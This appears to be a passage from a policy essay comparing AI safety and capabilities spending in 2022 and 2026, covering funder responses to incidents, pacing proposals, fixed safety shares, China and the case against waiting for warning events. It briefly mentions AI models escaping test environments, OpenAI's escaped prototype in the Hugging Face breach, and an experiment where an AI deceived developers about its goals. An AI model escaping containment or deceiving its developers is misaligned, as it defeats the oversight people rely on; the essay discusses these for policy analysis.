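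In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Washington think tank report from November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers give supporters of rapid AI development a reason to fund the centre. They argue that an AI accident could cause a public backlash like the one against nuclear power, so the government should pay for expertise that makes one less likely. Presenting safety as protection for the industry may suit the present administration better than warning about extinction.

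### China

No good total exists for safety spending in China. The newsletter ChinaTalk says independent Chinese safety groups have almost no money, although many talented graduates would like to do the work. It estimates charitable AI safety funding in the West at $250–600m a year, a range that includes the 2025 figure from Manifund's bulletin.

Chinese law is part of the reason Chinese donors give little to AI safety. Since 2016 charities have had to work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Chinese donors also prefer established causes such as education and health. Americans gave about 27 times as much to charity as the Chinese did in 2023, so even if Chinese donors gave the same share to AI safety, the total would be far smaller.

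Most Chinese safety work therefore happens in state-backed institutions with other duties. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also builds its own language models. ChinaTalk reports that China's counterpart to the British institute, launched in February 2025, is a network of people employed elsewhere and had no budget or staff of its own at launch. A warning event could quickly raise Chinese safety spending if senior officials took it seriously, but if they did not, few independent donors could respond.

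### Money after the incidents of 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $352m in August 2026 alone, the month after the Hugging Face breach, but it had announced the larger budget before the breach. In its May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it said it expected to make about $1bn of AI grants that year. The post mentions Claude Mythos Preview, so that model may have added to the urgency.

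Coefficient Giving cites other reasons for the expansion. Its head of AI safety grants now expects transformative AI sooner, largely because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software and the revenue growth of AI companies. News of AI's power therefore also attracts safety money, since a donor who worries about AI can see the same revenue figures as a reason to give faster. In the five-premise argument, such news mainly attracts investors and governments.

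Total planned giving by other charities also barely changed. Around July, estimates of the main funders' giving for 2026 were already about $1.8bn, almost the same as in November. Some individual funds grew. Lightcone Commons, a new group that advises donors, now expects to distribute about $45m in its first round, up from $15–25m. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63m in its main 2026 round after estimating $14–28m, but Moskovitz, a new donor, supplied $29m of that. Tallinn's share was about what the fund had given in all of 2025.

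Several new commitments followed the incidents more closely:

| Funder, 2026 | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Beckers, German investor, 14 September | €50m over three to seven years | people and young organisations working on AI risk |
| Mercor, AI training-data company, 15 September | $5m | safety research, including escapes from test environments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, undated | $5–20m prize | inspections between AI companies, aimed partly at such escapes |
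| Nvidia, 13 October | computing valued at $250m over five years | British research on the safety and security of AI agents |
| British government, 24 October | £120m | AI Security Institute |

Manifund lists the first four. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the British money in the context of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, which had put pressure on governments. Ministers were due to present a budget that week, so the incidents probably affected the size of the increase more than its date.

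Besides the £120m, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £295m for three other security measures, which pay for biological surveillance and countermeasures, AI for cyber defence and a centre that looks for software flaws. These could reduce harm from AI, but some would be useful even if AI posed no danger. The package also adds £60m to a fund that invests in British AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200m in model credits, which may cost them much less than their face value.

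If the British money lasts three or four years, the five commitments add roughly $110–150m a year. Safety spending by charities and governments totals about $1–2bn in 2026, so even if the incidents caused all five commitments, they raised that total by at most about 5–15%. Capital expenditure forecasts barely changed over the same months. On this evidence, the incidents may have raised the safety ratio slightly, though the figures don't include safety spending from companies' own budgets.

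Safety budgets probably grew as well. AWP's *OpenAI stärkt Sicherheitsmassnahmen bei Tests nach KI-Hacks* reports that OpenAI introduced automated monitoring for data theft and attempts to break safeguards, and suspended some tests until the new measures were in place. The cost of these measures is not public.

### The ratio in 2022 and 2026

Total safety spending in 2022 was an estimated $80–200m, assuming 400 staff at $200,000–500,000 each, including overheads and computing. In 2026, charities and governments together spend about $1bn if half of the charities' commitments pay for work within the year, and about $2bn if all of them do. For companies, a guess is that safety spending makes up 1–6% of research costs. The figure from Anthropic's measured week is at the top of that range.

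The broad ratio divides safety spending by all the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The narrow ratio divides it by the leading developers' research costs, which are harder to estimate. OpenAI spent $0.42bn on computing in 2022, when Google and Meta also had large AI laboratories, so the leading developers' research costs that year plausibly totalled $2–5bn. In 2026 Anthropic's research computing will cost at least $12bn if the second half of the year matches the first. Its total costs in the second quarter, about $10.3bn judging from projections that R&D World reports, set an upper limit on its research costs for that quarter. Including OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, research costs for 2026 come to roughly $50–100bn.

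| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $0.08–0.2bn | $1.5–8bn |
| Capital expenditure of the four companies | $159bn | $720–740bn |
| Broad safety ratio | 1:2,000 to 1:800 | 1:490 to 1:90 |
| Leading developers' research costs | $2–5bn | $50–100bn |
| Narrow safety ratio | 1:60 to 1:10 | 1:50 to 1:10 |

The broad ratio rose on these figures. It would have risen even if AI companies had spent nothing on safety in 2026, since money from charities and governments alone gives a ratio between 1:740 and 1:360. But total capital expenditure overstates AI spending more in 2022, when Amazon was building many warehouses, than in 2026. If AI accounted for a quarter of the total in 2022 and four fifths in 2026, the ratio was between 1:500 and 1:200 in 2022 and between 1:390 and 1:70 in 2026. Those ranges overlap, so a rise is probable but not certain.

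We can't tell whether the narrow ratio rose or fell, because its two ranges are almost identical. Most of the uncertainty is about what share of their research costs the companies spend on safety. If they spend 1%, the 2026 ratio is between 1:50 and 1:20, and if they spend 6%, it is between about 1:14 and 1:10. Publishing that percentage would do more to settle the question than better data on charities.

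Neither comparison isolates the effect of warning events, because both budgets would have grown without them. Staff numbers can be used to estimate that effect roughly for the period after ChatGPT. A trend fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical safety researchers in 2025, and the later count was 620, or 1.3 times as many. If policy and advocacy staff had grown at the predicted technical rate, the whole field would have reached about 645 people. It reached about 1,100, or 1.7 times as many.

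So ChatGPT and later events multiplied safety staff by perhaps 1.3 to 1.7, compared with the 1.4 to 1.9 estimated earlier for capabilities spending. The later staff count included organisations that the first one had missed, which makes the growth look larger than it was. But salaries and computing costs may have risen faster than staff numbers. These figures don't support a large fall in the safety ratio after ChatGPT, but they cannot rule out a small one.

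### Why safety money comes late

A company can order more chips within weeks, while a charity first has to find someone worth funding. Coefficient Giving expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30m in the first year, and possibly more than $100m. According to its recruitment post, hiring one fewer grantmaker would usually leave that money unspent for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this explanation in a reply to the post. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10m well, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who distribute millions after a month or two of work. The post's writer answered that some groups want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Coefficient's staff also spend much of their time working out which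 organisations are missing and recruiting founders, which takes longer than judging applications.

Alexander's doubt looks better supported after the summer of 2026. Coefficient Giving simplified its approvals and, 12 days after the first conversation, agreed to give $10m towards an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Its giving is on course to almost triple in a year, so slow grant-making was partly a choice. It still says staff time is the main limit on its impact.

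Other funders are slower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two calls for safety research in May and had announced no winners by November, so much of any response to the autumn's alarms would not appear in 2026 figures. *A genealogy of AI safety* also finds delays in its table of 323 events since 2005, where money and research attention tend to arrive years apart.

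AI safety has many beginners but far fewer experienced people who can supervise them and run organisations. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete research fellowships in the field in 2026, about twice the number of full-time staff in the 2025 count, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. While experienced people are scarce, extra money can still raise salaries and buy computing, but safety spending may then grow faster than safety research.

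Public budgets take longer to respond. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the timetable for the standards institute that houses the American centre. In June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, the administration was still reviewing how the institute would spend its 2026 money. Officials were already preparing the request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The July breach came too late for the administration's original 2027 request. Unless Congress adds money to the 2027 bills, the first ordinary budget to reflect the breach will be the one for fiscal 2028, which takes effect about 15 months after the breach.

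### Donations from AI wealth

A boom in capabilities can eventually fund safety work, because many shareholders in AI companies worry about AI. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, and Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give $250m in 2026. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

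Staff at AI companies may give much more. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects employees of the leading developers to become very rich when their companies go public, and many of them to spend money on changing AI policy. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370bn in charitable assets, which could support $37–100bn of giving a year across all causes. If, for illustration, 2% of that giving went to AI safety, it would come to $0.7–2bn a year, similar to the $1–2bn that charities and governments spend on it now. The owners may give later than they promise, choose other causes or see their shares lose value.

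Through these donations, ChatGPT may yet raise safety spending by more than the 2025 staff figures suggest. But the capabilities money came first, and the donations will arrive years later. Whether they make up for the delay depends on how much useful safety work is still possible by then. Coefficient Giving expects money received now to be worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It is expanding the field partly so that others can use the later donations.

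Leicht worries that Washington has too few safety groups to absorb the money. Most of them share one political strategy, so donors who dislike it would have to fund it anyway or keep their money, and very visible spending could provoke a backlash. Donors who still own AI shares also have a conflict of interest, because they would lose money under the strict regulation that some safety groups want. The Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

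Warnings also affect these donations through share prices. A demonstration like ChatGPT makes future donors richer by raising the value of their shares, while an accident that frightened customers and investors would make them poorer when they had the strongest reason to give.

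## Preparing for a warning before it comes

Donors and governments added only modestly to safety budgets in the months after the incidents of 2026. People who want the next warning to do more for safety have to decide what to prepare, and donors have to decide whether to fund safety work now or save their money until a warning makes other people listen.

### Spending now or saving for the alarm

A donor who saves a dollar for three years at 7% a year has $1.23 when an alarm comes. How much good that money does depends on the alarm's effects. If safety research grows with the square root of its budget, as part of it does in Gan's model, and other funders respond by quadrupling that budget, an extra dollar adds half as much research as before. If the alarm also speeds up AI development, some projects can no longer finish in time. The table assumes that this faster development halves the value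 of later work.

| What the alarm brings | Value of the saved dollar, if a dollar spent today is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| Neither more safety money nor less time | 1.23 |
| Four times as much safety money | 0.61 |
| Less time | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.31 |

Saving for a warning is better than spending now only if the warning changes little. If the objection to warning events is wrong and safety money becomes plentiful, the donor's savings are worth less because many others are giving. If the objection is right and investors speed up AI development, the savings pay for work that arrives too late. The numbers are illustrative, but spending now is better once the warning cuts the value of later work by about a fifth, well short of half. A donor who waits also risks that the warning never comes.

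The case for early spending is strongest for training. If each experienced researcher can make one newcomer independent every two years, one person trained today becomes four in four years, while newcomers funded in the fourth year still need supervisors. The real multiplier is smaller because some of those people will leave or go to work on capabilities. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes human alignment researchers as too scarce and slow, and expresses hope that AI will do much of the work. That is a reason to save, since a later dollar might buy far more research. But the essay adds that even automated researchers need enough time at each stage of AI development.

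Donors once had a better reason to save their money. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A donor could have given the same reason for not funding alignment experiments that year. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and if he is right, donors no longer have that reason to wait.

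Political work is different because a warning can make the same effort much more effective. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that willingness to act on AI could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than it is now. His guess is about politics rather than budgets, but even a small part of such an increase would justify reserving some money for the weeks after a warning, when public budgets are still more than a year from responding. The reserve need not be large, since drafting and briefing cost little compared with research.

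### Plans, draft laws and trusted advisers

After a frightening event, officials know they must do something but seldom know what. They have to act within weeks, so they tend to use proposals that already exist and ask people they already know. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the American invasion of Iraq as an example. The attacks of September 2001 came from a group based mainly in Afghanistan, but some American officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

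The political scientist Thomas Birkland found a more ordinary version of this in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares how Congress responded to different kinds of disaster. An organised community of scientists and engineers had ideas for reducing future earthquake damage, and used each large earthquake to promote those ideas. There was no comparable community for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

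Advisers mattered after Sputnik too. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had led a secret study of surprise attack for Eisenhower in 1954 and 1955. Eisenhower made him his science adviser within weeks of the launch, and Killian's committee helped persuade him to put a civilian agency in charge of space. But Killian's earlier study had urged the government to develop long-range missiles faster. Officials will listen to an adviser they trust whether the advice favors safety or capabilities, so safety groups need more than access to officials.

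Preparation helped in 2026 as well. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe an AI Incident Reporting Act that members of Congress had introduced in June, the month before the Hugging Face breach. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, such as OpenAI's escaped prototype. Having a bill already drafted saves time after an event, but it still needs enough votes to pass, and this one did not become law that year.

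After the November elections, by Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters of a strong law would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin guesses that winning them over will take another shock at least as great as the breach and Coxon's resignation. Until then, he recommends attaching money for the American testing centre, CAISSI, to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84m a year, more than eight times its present budget, and let it advise senior officials directly.

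Laws written for today's politics may not suit the public mood after a disaster. Current bills try to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. Wiblin expects an angry public to care much less about sparing the companies, and thinks many more legislators who know little about AI would join the debate. He predicts the slogan will be "ban superintelligence", and advises people to draft laws for those conditions now.

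The main objection is that everyone else can prepare too. AI companies employ lobbyists, and defence ministries keep lists of systems they would like to buy. After the breach, Nvidia was ready to promote open models, and OpenAI was ready to enrol more customers for its hacking tools. Preparing may therefore only keep safety groups from falling further behind. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, an essay on public attitudes to AI, argues that anger about many different harms could slow the companies, provided people don't come to see AI as a race for survival or mainly as a security matter. A plan that doesn't answer the question about China will probably lose to one that does.

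### A fixed share for safety

If a warning raises capabilities budgets faster than safety budgets, the most direct remedy is to tie the two together in advance. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They repeated the call in *Science* in May 2024. Under such a rule, investors who doubled a company's AI research budget would also double its required safety spending, even if they weren't thinking about danger.

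Anthropic put about 6% of its research computing into safety in the week it measured. Raising that share to a third would multiply safety work by about 5.6 and cut capability work by 29%. If progress grows with the square root of the computing used, capabilities would advance about 16% more slowly. Together, the larger share and the slower progress would allow about 6.6 times as much safety work before AI reaches any given level of capability.

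The rule protects the ratio of safety to capabilities spending, but an alarm could still leave too little time for safety research that can't be hurried. The money would also be hard to spend well at first. A third of the leading developers' research costs in 2026 would be roughly $17–33bn, at least eight times what charities and governments together spend on AI safety. A company that had to reach a third within a year would be tempted to relabel other work as safety research.

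No large developer is known to have adopted the one-third rule. The nearest thing to a test is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to solve the problem within four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, rather than a fifth of whatever it would have later. As a rough comparison, a fifth of OpenAI's computing costs in 2022 is about $84m, or 0.5% of its computing costs in 2025. The company had probably secured far more by July 2023 than it paid for in 2022, but a fixed amount's share still shrinks quickly when the total grows so fast.

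OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept even the smaller promise. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Journalists reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never given it anything near 20%.

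One broken pledge doesn't show that fixed shares must fail. This one had no published definition, no yearly accounts, no outsider with the right to check and no penalty. It also came under the kind of pressure that such a rule should resist, because ChatGPT's success had made every chip valuable to the product teams. A share written into law or investors' funding terms would stand a better chance, but it would still need a stable definition of safety work. A fixed share may also be the wrong goal, since the best plan in Gan's model lowers the share as capability grows.

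### Pacing the frontier

Limiting the speed of development would directly preserve time for safety work. In the earlier example where progress kept pace with spending, the warning left time for only $1.6bn of safety work. If a rule had kept advanced AI ten years away, the same yearly safety budget would have added up to $8bn. The ratio of safety to capabilities spending would have fallen just as far, but this would have mattered much less because the extra capabilities money could not have sped up development.

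In July 2026 employees of the AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for pacing AI development. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that none can slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, though the organisers had probably begun work on it earlier. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

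That restraint helped it attract 1,224 signatures at first. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) puts the number at nearly 1,400 by mid-September. According to Fortune (2026), senior executives signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Most employees did not sign, and Mowshowitz quotes a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

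Soares thought the letter was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the commutes it might provide. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but thought a stronger text would have lost many of the signatures that made the letter matter.

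The idea of agreeing in advance when to stop is older. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that the results of safety tests trigger a pause, and cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that AGI laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts could agree with this in a survey without committing to anything. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, because a company with a new model to sell has every reason to set the threshold high.

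The Institute for Progress wants governments to settle that question early. In its version of pacing, officials would first work out which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computers to safety research, protection for society, or wider use of existing AI. These uses affect the safety ratio differently. Suppose a company uses 6 units of research computing for safety and 94 for capabilities, a ratio of about 1:16. Moving 20 units from capabilities to safety would make the ratio about 1:3. Using those 20 units to serve customers instead would make it only about 1:12, and the income could later pay for more capability research.

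The institute isn't sure that the benefits of pacing will outweigh its downsides, which include slower progress on medicines and slower economic growth, so it recommends only preparations that would be useful anyway. It also says that paced development might still be much faster than today's. The institute worries that without such a plan, politicians facing public fury would choose a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

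Companies have started to take small steps on their own. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as an employee, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would add mandatory testing and a limit on AI's ability to improve itself, but he rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

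Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Together they are perhaps 3% of the staff. This is a real shift of resources towards safety, and it happened without a new accident.

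The delay is small compared with the acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Losing six weeks would reduce that to about 1.8 times over a year. Even this overstates the effect, because smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, though one day's trading proves little.

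Critics question whether AI companies' calls to slow down are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think Anthropic's first appeal, in June, was a genuine call to slow down. The New York politician Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. It is consistent for a company to want restraint only if everyone else is bound, but opposing audits is hard to reconcile with that position because nobody can check restraint without them.

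### Losing ground to China

The American government's main objection is that China would overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. Beijing's response, which called Amodei's appeal fearmongering, gives that claim some support. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

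The danger of falling behind may be smaller than Bessent implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader, and who loses some of that help if the leader slows down. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the American lead if Chinese progress continued unchanged, and less if it slowed too.

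ChinaTalk also considers making American companies wait longer before releasing finished models. That would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. But a company could keep improving its models privately during the wait, so the rule would do little about a system that escapes before release, as OpenAI's did.

Many officials would like a bigger lead before slowing down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer. The implicit answer was always "further". Without a number agreed beforehand, every warning can become a reason to extend the lead first, which means spending more on capabilities. Setting that number is as much a part of preparing for a warning as drafting a law.

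In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and restrain neither side. The channel could still help both governments learn of an accident at the same time, which, judging by the race models, would have some value. In November Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that America opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

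### The case against relying on events

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that many people in AI safety use the prospect of a warning shot as an excuse to avoid the work of persuasion. She says a warning works only if people already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT worked as a warning for Elmore, who had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation. Within months of seeing one do so, she had left her job to campaign, while most people who saw the same chatbot just started using it.

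Elmore asks what would happen if an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment killed several thousand patients. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers and relatives offered their own explanations. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have moved on, and the next such case would shock people less. She thinks experts do no better. Many had said for years that they would want to stop if an AI deceived its developers about its goals, but when an experiment showed something like that, they argued about whether it counted.

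The Hugging Face breach went better than Elmore's scenario. OpenAI identified the cause within days of Hugging Face's disclosure, and politicians and many employees quickly understood what it meant. But this partly supports her argument, because the people who reacted most usefully had already been thinking about escapes. In early June, more than six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

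Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn enough from an accident, even if everyone took it seriously. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If a warning brings the field more money, developers may spend it on more retraining rather than on understanding why their models misbehave.

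They also expect any accident that people survive to involve an AI much weaker than the kind they fear most, because a superintelligence would not leave its opponents a second chance. The public could then fix the weaker system's fault and feel safe. Anyone less certain that the first real failure would be fatal has more reason to value small accidents, and the long list of minor escapes in 2026 suggests that developers will get at least some practice. Either way, Elmore, Yudkowsky and Soares all recommend persuading people now, using the evidence that already exists.

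Elmore's first objection is moral. She refuses to hope for a disaster because she is trying to prevent disasters, and she finds it callous to look forward to other people's deaths because they might help win an argument. Someone can expect an accident and prepare for it without wishing for it, as a hospital prepares for a train crash. Preparing is harder to separate from wishing when a researcher has to choose projects. A safeguard that stops small failures but not large ones might save lives this year and also remove the evidence that would have led people to prevent something worse.

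Withholding such a safeguard would mean letting identifiable people die for a speculative and unlikely political gain. By Bensinger's rough odds, it would have a small chance of helping and a larger chance of making matters worse. A researcher who thinks the public needs to see the danger can show it without victims, for example by removing part of a model's safety training in a sealed laboratory and publishing how it then behaves.
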